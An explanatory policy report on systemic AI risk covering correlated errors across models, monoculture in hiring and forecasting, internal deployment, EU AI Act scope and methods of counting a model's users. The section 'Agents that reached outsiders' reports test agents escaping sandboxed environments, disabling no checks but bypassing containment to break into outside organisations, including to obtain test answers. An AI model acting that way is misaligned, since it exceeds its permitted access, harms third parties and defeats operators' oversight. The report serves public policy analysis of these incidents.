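Let N be the number of users, r each user's chance of harm, and ρ the correlation between the harm to any two users. At ρ = 0, harm to one user reveals nothing about harm to another, and at ρ = 1, either everyone suffers harm or no one does. Statisticians measure the spread of outcomes by the variance, whose square root is the standard deviation. Each user contributes r(1 − r) to the variance. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of users contributes a further ρr(1 − r), because their fates are linked. The sum is:

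> Expected number harmed = Nr
>
> Variance = Nr(1 − r)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For a million users and a 1% chance of harm, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected number harmed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | about 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 9,950 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 31,500 |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 99,500 |

Without correlation, almost every month would have between 9,700 and 10,300 victims. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is three times the average, which is possible only if there are many quiet months and a few with very many victims. For example, there could be 109,000 victims in about one month out of every eleven and none in the others. Hospitals that could treat 10,000 extra patients every month might be unable to cope with 109,000 at once.

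If errors are independent, quadrupling the number of users only doubles the standard deviation of the monthly total, so bad months become milder relative to the average. But with any fixed correlation above zero, the standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to the number of users, and adding more users no longer makes bad months relatively milder.

One advantage of shared errors is that they are easier to notice and correct. If a thousand doctors follow the same faulty model, repairing it can protect all their patients, provided that somebody spots the pattern before the harm occurs, whereas a thousand different mistakes would have to be found one by one.

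### Kleinberg and Raghavan's result

Researchers call widespread dependence on one algorithm a monoculture, after the planting of a single crop variety that one disease can wipe out. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled firms that hire from the same group of applicants. They proved that a monoculture can do damage even if no disaster strikes and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

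In a hypothetical example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is suitable, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm has its own human reviewer, who ranks the suitable applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. The firm that chooses first has a 60% chance of hiring the suitable applicant. If it hires someone else, the second firm's reviewer has a 70% chance of ranking the suitable applicant above the remaining unsuitable one. The chance that either firm hires the suitable applicant is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%.

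Now suppose both firms buy the same software, which ranks the suitable applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, so the chance that one of them hires the suitable applicant is 0.70 + 0.15, or 85%. The software is better than either reviewer, but the second firm no longer assesses the applicants independently.

Neither firm has a reason to switch back alone. With the software, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the suitable applicant. A firm that returned to its own reviewer while its rival kept the software would have only a 40.5% chance. Yet together the firms do worse than they did before using the software.

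The outcome depends on the probabilities assumed. If the software ranked the right applicant first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, the firms' combined chance would be 90%, higher than with independent reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those the algorithm favours receive several offers and can choose among them, while firms still fill a similar number of jobs.

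When firms screen applicants with language models, a person rejected by one firm may be more likely to be rejected by the others. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real CVs against job descriptions and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Random ranking is a weak baseline, since competent firms should agree to some extent about who is qualified. But if all 20 firms used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview, so using a mixture of models did keep many people from being rejected everywhere.

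### Whether competing models help

Competition should make errors less correlated if rival companies' models fail on different occasions. In the earlier example, if the million users are divided equally among four companies, with a correlation of 0.1 between users of the same model and none between users of different models, the standard deviation falls from about 31,500 to 15,700. But if the correlation between users of different models is 0.08, it falls only to about 29,000. The benefit of competition therefore depends on how different the models are, which can't be inferred from the number of companies.

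Copies of a single model tend to make similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI agents bet on the answers to questions. The errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation (ρ) of about 0.68. At that correlation, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, which is the number of copies, N, divided by the bracket in the variance formula, 1 + (N − 1)ρ. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent alone.

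Models from rival companies may not be much more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but removing the questions suspected of this hardly changed the correlation.

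Kim and colleagues compared many more models, two at a time, on multiple-choice tests. One comparison covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four answers each. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, the rate for 349 models was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more alike, as expected, but so were more accurate models, even from different companies. If this pattern continues, competition to build the most accurate model could make the leading products more alike.

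Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether such comparisons measure monoculture at all. Even unrelated models can make the same mistakes, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. When the researchers accounted for the difficulty of each question and answer in the same data, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

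Jo and colleagues also found a flaw in their correction for question difficulty. They estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the question just looks hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not seem correlated, but the correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

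Models may all fail on the same question because they share training data or because the question is hard for all of them. The cause makes little difference to people who act on the wrong answers, since they are harmed together either way, but it does affect the remedy. A developer could avoid a blind spot that comes from shared training data by using different data, but a question that is hard for every model will stay hard until some model improves.

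These correlations can't be used directly as ρ in the table above, because they come from asking different models the same question, whereas real users ask about different things at different times. The correlation in harm between two random users is probably far below 0.77. But even a correlation of 0.001 makes the standard deviation about thirty times as large as it would be with independent errors.

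The evidence on writing and ideas is also in dispute. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They concluded that the models converge on similar ideas, which could make human thought more uniform over time.

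Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to different requests. They paired responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so sharing a request did not explain all of the similarity. In the new test, 80% of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics. Neither group collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that different prompts could make the responses more varied, and users can change their prompts without waiting for developers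 to retrain the models.

Similar models harm public judgement only if people adopt their errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' later predictions, but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and were more accurate than all three models studied, so they had little reason to copy them, whereas ordinary users may be more trusting.

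Competition probably helps more against failures at one company, such as an outage or a faulty update, than against errors that come from similar training data and methods. Hacker and colleagues also count the simultaneous failure of several models as a systemic risk. A firm that wants protection from both kinds of failure may need something other than another language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents each build a portfolio, warns that agents based on one model could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several developers and adding calculation software that does not depend on a language model.

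### What bank supervisors measure besides size

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer. A smaller bank that processes payments for hundreds of others may be irreplaceable, so losing it can be more dangerous than losing a large bank whose customers can quickly move elsewhere. Supervisors therefore score banks on several indicators, as the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* describes. Banks above a cut-off go into groups that determine how much extra capital they must hold to absorb losses, and supervisors can move a bank to a different group if they think its score is misleading.

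The score has five parts, each worth 20%, according to the standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee: size, activity across borders, connections with other institutions, complexity, and substitutability, or how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is.

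A similar score for AI would distinguish between models with the same number of users. Suppose two models each have 50 million users. People use one to draft emails and could switch to a rival in minutes. The other is part of the software that most hospitals in a country use to decide which patients to see first, and the hospitals no longer have staff who could do the work without it. The models are equal in size, but the hospital model is far more important when the score also counts connections and substitutability. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of dependence out of their definition of reach, which covers only how many people interact with a model directly.

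A score with several parts also gives a company ways to become less dangerous without losing customers. A BIS analysis found that the average score of the most important banks had fallen since 2013, mainly because they had become less complex and less connected, even though most of the underlying indicators had grown in money terms. The scores are relative to the rest of the industry, so this does not prove that the rules made the system safer. For AI, the equivalent might be keeping a manual procedure ready in a hospital, or building an app that can run on more than one company's model.

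Substitutability is a weak point in the comparison with banking. If a payments bank fails, a financially sound rival can take over its customers and process their payments. A hospital that can switch to another model within an hour is similarly protected from an outage. But if both models recommend the same wrong dose, switching does not prevent the error, and the hospital would discover this only by testing both models on the same cases.

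## Risks that do not depend on the number of users

A model can do harm before the public has access to it. Developers test new models and use them for their own programming and research, a practice called internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*), and some models never leave the company that trained them. In 2026 several models under test broke into the computers of outside organisations, and the model most responsible for the best-known break-in had no public users.

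### Agents that reached outsiders

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

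Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) dates the earliest case to April and quotes Anthropic's count of six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed.

That is about one run in 23,500, so a tester who watched a hundred runs would probably have seen no intrusions. At the same rate, a million runs would produce about 43 intrusions, even if the model gained no users. The rate may not apply to other tests, because four of the six runs affected the same organisation and a single fault in one test may account for most of the total.

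In September, Google disclosed a similar case in which a Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had treated the access as within the scope of the exercise.

These incidents are evidence that agents can cross boundaries their operators thought secure, but the known damage was small, and they don't show that a catastrophe was close. OpenAI's test ran without safeguards that a public product would have, so it is weak evidence of how often a public chatbot would behave this way. It is more relevant to internal use, because developers often run internal models with fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request.

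### Faster research and stolen copies

A model used only inside a company can still affect products with hundreds of millions of users if it helps to build them. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had written about 90% of the company's internal code. OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An internal research agent may be able to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs. If it introduces a flaw into the next model and nobody notices, everyone who uses that model is exposed, even if the agent had only a few hundred users.

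The larger worry is that each generation of models could help produce a more capable one, until progress outruns people's ability to understand or control the results. The speed of this process depends on what limits AI research. More capable agents would speed up research a great deal if the main limit is programming, but less if it is the supply of chips or the time that large experiments take. None of these limits has much to do with how many customers a company has.

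Theft of a model is a separate danger because the developer cannot filter or control how a stolen copy is used, just as it cannot with a downloaded open-weight model. Running the copy takes expensive hardware, so a government or a well-funded criminal group is more dangerous than an individual thief. Either could run thousands of copies at once but would count as only one new user.

### Giving a powerful model to a few organisations first

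Developers can also keep the number of users small on purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of enterprise partners, according to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic restricted access because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and a general release would have given that ability to attackers and defenders on the same day.

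Restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula can illustrate its value. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, attackers could use 25 when each side found 50. If defenders receive the model early and repair 80 flaws before attackers get anything similar, an attacker who then finds 50 can expect only 10 of them to be unrepaired. The benefit shrinks if attackers soon obtain a comparable model elsewhere.

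Even a few weeks may matter, because AI has shortened the time needed to turn a flaw into an attack. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models could produce working exploits within minutes or hours, for a fraction of what human experts cost.

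One objection to restricted release is that it lets a company decide who will be protected. A large bank with access can repair its systems months before a smaller competitor or a hospital without it. Governments may also depend on the company's goodwill. According to an EU action plan published by the Council of the EU, frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the EU. In July 2026 the European Commission announced that it would work with ENISA on a plan for "structured access" to help public and private organisations obtain advanced AI models for cybersecurity. If governments and developers agreed criteria in advance, access would depend less on a developer's commercial relationships.

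Restricting access also reduces outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper point out that user complaints, independent research, press coverage and examination by competitors all produce evidence about a public product. There is no such evidence about a purely internal model. There is some about a restricted model, but partners who want to keep their access have a reason to be discreet, and independent researchers may be unable to check what the developer reports.

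Limiting a model to a short list of users does not guarantee that only those users have access. Within days of the Mythos Preview release, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access through an outside supplier's systems. Unauthorised use is less serious than theft of the model's weights, because the developer can block the access once it discovers how the group got in. But each additional partner or supplier is another organisation whose security failures could give outsiders access.

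The argument for restricted release is strongest when the restriction is temporary and the early users repair software that everyone relies on. Fixing a widely used web browser, for example, protects millions of people who never use the model. The argument is much weaker when early users only secure their own networks or use the model to get ahead of competitors.

### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

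Supplying a model to selected businesses in the EU probably counts as placing it on the market, so a restricted release would not avoid the AI Act. Purely internal use is harder to classify because the Act treats models and systems differently. It applies to providers that place an AI system on the market or put it into service, including for their own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Read literally, the Act could cover a company's internal coding agent as a system but not the model inside it, even though the systemic-risk duties apply to the model.

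Pistillo, of Apollo Research, argues that the gap is smaller than it looks. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, if a provider builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. An agent needs tools, permissions and connections to the company's computers to do useful work, which makes it a system. Kwon and Casper also think this would bring most internal models in operational use under the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

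Companies could respond by citing the same recital, which lifts the duties when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only runs experiments might meet these conditions, but one that writes code for a public chatbot would be unlikely to. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let them override the articles.

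A developer that uses a model only in California is not putting it into service in the EU. However, the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Pistillo suggests that it could therefore still apply if staff in Europe use the model's output, such as research results produced by an agent abroad.

One of the AI Act's two exemptions for research, Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 distinguishes this from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to study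 deception would be scientific research, but using an agent to improve the next commercial model would not.

Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in the analogy. Some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in a product. The EU's data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, so a company could cite that law to support a wider exemption.

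Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. This exemption is the more obvious defence for a company whose model escaped during a test. But providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life, including development before release. A badly contained test could therefore breach this duty if the Act covers the model.

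### The investigations the Commission is considering

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has faced these questions since the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said in October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Commission said it also convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves.

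In December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission found a breach, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

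The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers quoted in October had doubted that the Act covered the incidents, because both companies' models were being tested when they escaped. Much may depend on each model's status at the time, because Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before a model is on the market or in service. That makes it a weak defence for tests of a model that customers already use. It is a much better defence for a model used only for research, and OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to an internal research model. If OpenAI's staff were also using that model in their daily work, Recital 97 might still bring it under the Act.

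OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require developers to report future breaches. Even where the Act applies, regulators may know little about an internal model before something goes wrong. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties, and signatories must submit a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a model used only internally, the main document regulators receive is a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

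### Laws that name internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid part of this dispute by explicitly covering internal use. Both require large frontier developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developers must review those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and send regulators a confidential summary of the risks every quarter.

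Neither law defines "extensively". A model might begin as an experiment with ten researchers and gradually become something the whole company relies on, with no clear point at which its use became extensive. The quarterly reports are summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking them against the underlying tests. A regulator would learn that a risky internal model exists, which is more than the EU's rules guarantee, but would have to trust the company's description of it.

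The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, whether or not they had released the model. It would also ban them from deploying a model without complying, but its definition of deployment covers only models that have left the developer's custody. A company that never released its model could therefore ignore the request without violating the ban.

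Rules on reporting incidents can be narrower than rules on assessing risk. Arnold and Llerena examined whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. All three laws use the same four categories of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

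It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely used every means available to finish the task. It is even harder to show that one intrusion with limited damage materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report. They object that officials would often need the report to find out whether the law required one, and propose that unexpected behaviour and security failures should be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

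### Exposure and the harm one copy can do

User numbers measure exposure, meaning how many people could receive a wrong answer, how many potential criminals have access to the model, and how many customers would lose service in an outage.

User numbers do not measure how much harm a single copy of a model can do. A writing assistant with 50 million users and no ability to act outside its chat window has 250,000 times as many users as a research agent with 200, but the agent can change a company's software and start training runs. Assessing the agent requires knowing what it is capable of, which computers it can reach, which safeguards are switched off, how often it runs and how quickly someone would notice a problem. The AI Act's presumption based on training compute can at least identify a powerful model before it has any users, but regulators cannot tell from compute what permissions the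 developer has given it. Without adding a single user, a developer could double the agent's potential for harm in an afternoon by connecting it to another system.

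## How a model's users are counted

Anyone who wants to measure exposure must first decide who counts as a user. In the earlier example, a developer's model ended up in a drafting assistant at a law firm. Suppose the firm has accounts for 300 lawyers, of whom 180 use the assistant in a given month and 90 in a given week. One of them posts the faulty summary that half a million people see. Depending on the definition, this chain gives the model anywhere from one user to half a million:

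| Type of count | Number |
|---|---|
| Business customers of the developer | 1 |
| Registered accounts | 300 |
| Monthly active users | 180 |
| Weekly active users | 90 |
| People who see the output | 500,000 |

No single company knows all these numbers. The developer knows only its own customer, the firm that fine-tuned the model. The maker of the assistant knows how many lawyers log in, and the social network knows how many people saw the post.

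### What companies disclose

OpenAI usually reports weekly users and Google monthly users, so their headline figures are not directly comparable. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 900 million in February 2026, according to DoNews. Google's Gemini app had over 750 million monthly users at the time of Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* and passed a billion in October 2026.

A monthly count cannot be lower than a weekly count from the same month, and it is often much higher. If a million people each open an app once a month on a random day, the app has a million monthly users, about 230,000 weekly users and about 33,000 daily users. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is therefore probably larger than the difference between their headline figures.

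Counts of paying customers are far smaller. In February ChatGPT had over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Alphabet had sold over 8 million seats of Gemini Enterprise, the workplace version of Gemini, but a seat is a licence for one employee, who may never use it.

A company may also count each product's users separately. 9to5Google took an earlier Gemini figure to cover only the standalone app. AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, had 75 million daily users at the time. Someone who used both would appear in both counts, so their sum would not be the number of people who use Google's models.

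Google measures the use of its API in tokens. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts the traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. That traffic would represent 4.6 billion people if each used 10,000 tokens a day, but only 46 million if each used a million, as a programmer with several agents might.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, groups customers by how much they spend. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 of them spend more than $100,000. A company that pays $75 a month for each employee would spend $100,000 a year on about 111 people, while another could spend the same amount on an app with hundreds of thousands of users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's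 IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so many people use Claude through another company.

The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish a user figure for the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to September 2026, but this covers only ChatGPT's search feature, and OpenAI warns against using the figure for any other purpose. A regulator could not work out from any of these disclosures how many people in the EU used a particular model in a given month.

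### A proposal for measuring reach

Röttger and colleagues propose getting that number from the companies that give people access to models. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes the lawyer in the example but excludes the half a million readers, as well as people whose spam filter or social media feed relies on a model. Röttger and colleagues exclude these groups because almost every internet user encounters the output of the major models somewhere, so counting them would not help a regulator tell one model from another.

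Excluding readers from the count is a drawback, because a text can mislead them whether or not they asked for it. If a hundred newspaper editors used a biased model to write articles for ten million readers, the model's reach would be counted as only 100 people. Google's search engine is a borderline case, since it often places an AI-written summary above its links. Someone who types a query has given an input and received a response, so the definition seems to include them, even if they wanted only the links.

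The count itself has three steps:

1. Each company that offers a general-purpose model through an app or API counts how many users sent that model more than N requests in a set period, such as a month.
2. Companies with enough users send their counts for each model to the regulator every month.
3. The regulator adds up the reports for each model and compares the total with a threshold.

Under the proposal, whoever gives people access to a model must report how many users it has, whether or not they developed it. If a hosting company offers an open-weight model, the company reports the number of its own customers who use it. The proposal excludes copies that individuals run for themselves. It covers company intranets as well as public websites, since a large employer may give tens of thousands of people access to a model that outsiders never see.

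N should be higher than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. The choice of N can greatly change the count. Suppose six million people send more than one request in a month, and three million send more than ten. Raising N from one to ten would halve the reported number of users without any change in how people used the model.

For an API, Röttger and colleagues would count customers. They reject counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, because one customer can create many keys and use each with several models. Counting requests would be no better, since a single customer may send millions. But a customer may be a company with its own popular app, so counting only API customers can greatly understate a model's reach. The app's operator must therefore report its users too.

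Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require reports from hundreds of companies. They suggest that reach should matter for systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. The AI Act's figure is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Nobody yet knows how users are spread across companies and models, so they recommend collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

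### Why not use public data?

Public numbers, such as a model's download count on Hugging Face, would be simpler to use but do not show how many people use the model. One company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated testing system may download it a thousand times without serving anyone. Download totals also never fall, so they cannot show when people stop using a model. Röttger and colleagues add that download figures do not isolate use in the EU and do not exist for closed models. They reject search volume, news coverage, social media mentions and "stars" on the code-sharing site GitHub for similar reasons. Some of these measures are also easy to manipulate.

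If the regulator used surveys, it would not have to rely on companies to report honestly. However, the AI Act regulates models, and most people who use ChatGPT do not know which model they are using, let alone which version. The regulator would also need to survey large, representative samples across the EU about once a month, because a model's popularity can change quickly. Röttger and colleagues accept that a survey might give reasonable estimates for a product or a family of models.

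The proposed method depends on companies reporting their user numbers accurately, and a company just above a threshold has a reason to report a lower number. To check these numbers, a regulator would need either the power to inspect the company's records or an independent estimate for comparison.

### A worked count

Suppose three million people use a developer's own app enough to count as users, and 500 business customers use its API enough to count. One of those customers runs a writing app with two million users, each of whom sends more than N requests to the developer's model.

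| Step | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Without the customer's report | 3,000,000 + 500 | 3,000,500 |
| With the customer's report | 3,000,500 + 2,000,000 | 5,000,500 |
| Remove the customer's own API account | 5,000,500 − 1 | 5,000,499 |
| Remove 600,000 people who use both apps | 5,000,499 − 600,000 | 4,400,499 |

The regulator would miss 40% of the total without the customer's report, but including it causes double counting in two places. The customer is counted once as an API account and again through its two million users, but this adds only one to the total. Even if all 500 customers ran apps, this error would be at most 500.

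The overlap between the apps matters much more. If nobody uses both, the model reaches about five million people, but if everyone who uses the writing app also uses the developer's app, it reaches only about three million. The overlap of 600,000 is an invented figure between these extremes. If the threshold were five million, adding the two apps' user counts would put the model over it, even though only 4.4 million people use it. Röttger and colleagues recognise that the same person may use a model through several companies, but expect the effect on the totals to be negligible. That seems optimistic for popular models, which are built into many products.

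The regulator could not remove the overlap from the reports because they contain only totals, not users' names. Matching names would require companies to share personal data. A survey could help, since people can usually say which apps they use even if they cannot name the models inside them.

The reports would also miss some people. If the other 499 customers each ran an app with 900 users and the reporting threshold were 1,000, none of those customers would report, and the count would omit up to 449,100 people. That would offset about three-quarters of the overlap in this example, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out in practice.

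### How the Digital Services Act counts

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly active users ("recipients") in the EU at least every six months. The average covers the previous six months, so it lags behind growth. A new service that gains 10 million active users each month would have 60 million in its sixth month but an average of only 35 million, below the 45 million at which the heaviest duties begin.

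The European Commission staff guide *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) counts anyone who views content on a platform as an "active recipient", whether or not they log in, click or buy anything. Sellers and advertisers also count. For search engines, only people who submit a query and see the results count.

The two definitions would treat AI output differently. The half a million people who saw the lawyer's post count as active recipients of the social network but fall outside Röttger and colleagues' definition of reach. The search engine rule is much closer to Röttger and colleagues' idea of direct interaction, but it counts anyone who makes a single query, whereas they would require more than N requests.

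Companies must avoid counting the same person twice where possible, for example when someone uses both a phone and a laptop. But the Act does not allow them to track people for this purpose, so some double counting is unavoidable. Companies may leave out bots they can identify. The guide also describes active recipients as everyone who has engaged with the service at least once in six months, which could confuse a company doing the calculation. If a different 10 million people visited each month, the service would have 60 million visitors over six months but a monthly average of 10 million.

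The Commission and the fashion retailer Zalando disagreed about how to count the users of Zalando's website. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the part of the business that handles other sellers' goods is a platform under the Act. Zalando estimated that around 30 million people used that part, based on the value of the other sellers' sales. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people. Euronews (2025) reported that the EU's General Court accepted the higher figure in September 2025 because Zalando could not tell which users had seen other sellers' listings.

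The court accepted some overcounting. It reasoned, as Garot explains in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*, that the exact number matters little because designation depends on whether a service passes a threshold. The court also accepted that services may count a visitor only after a minimum visit of between 3 and 45 seconds, depending on what they offer. An AI regulator could borrow the Zalando approach and attribute all of an app's users to a model if the company could not show which of them had used it. This would give companies a strong reason to keep good records, though it could greatly exaggerate the reach of a model that answers few requests.

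Precise numbers matter more when they determine a payment. The Commission charges the largest services a supervisory fee that depends partly on their number of users. According to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission calculated TikTok's fee for 2023 using estimates from SensorTower and Similarweb, two companies that measure app and website traffic. The court allowed outside estimates but annulled the fee decisions for TikTok and Meta because the Commission should first have set out its method in a delegated act, a binding EU rule that adds detail to a law. It gave the Commission a year to do so and kept the fees in force until then. Garot reports that the Commission has appealed, as has Zalando in its own case.

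The EU avoided some of this uncertainty in the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. *Annex DMA* sets out how to count active end users and active business users for each type of service. A similar annex for AI models could fix N, the reporting period and the treatment of API customers before a company can dispute its count.

### Versions, routers and agents

A service's users are easier to count than a model's because a service keeps its name and web address when the technology behind it changes. ChatGPT has run on many models, and one of them, GPT-4o, had several dated versions. Suppose an app with 12 million monthly users replaces one version with another in the middle of a month. If everyone uses the app in both halves of the month, each version has 12 million users that month. The next month the old version has none, although the new one may have inherited its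 biases.

Many apps also use a router, software that chooses which model should answer each request. An easy question might go to a small, cheap model and a hard one to a larger model. Suppose each of the 12 million people sends 24 requests a month, which the router divides equally among three models, so that each model receives eight requests from each person. The reported reach then depends on N:

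| Minimum use | Reach of each model | Users of the app |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 requests | 12 million | 12 million |
| More than 10 requests | 0 | 12 million |

With the higher minimum, a popular app's three models would each have no counted users. With the lower one, the three models' figures would add up to 36 million users, although the app has only 12 million. A regulator could reduce the problem by counting closely related versions as one model, but it would have to define "closely related". Grouping versions would also not help with apps that route requests among models from different companies.

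Counts of people who use a model without an account can be too high or too low. Röttger and colleagues would count unique IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. Someone who uses a model at home, at work and on a phone may have three addresses and so count as three people. But if the count includes only addresses that send at least ten requests, and that person sends four from each, they are not counted at all. Thousands of students may also share a university's few addresses. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through another computer, can make someone in Paris appear to be in New York, and so outside the EU.

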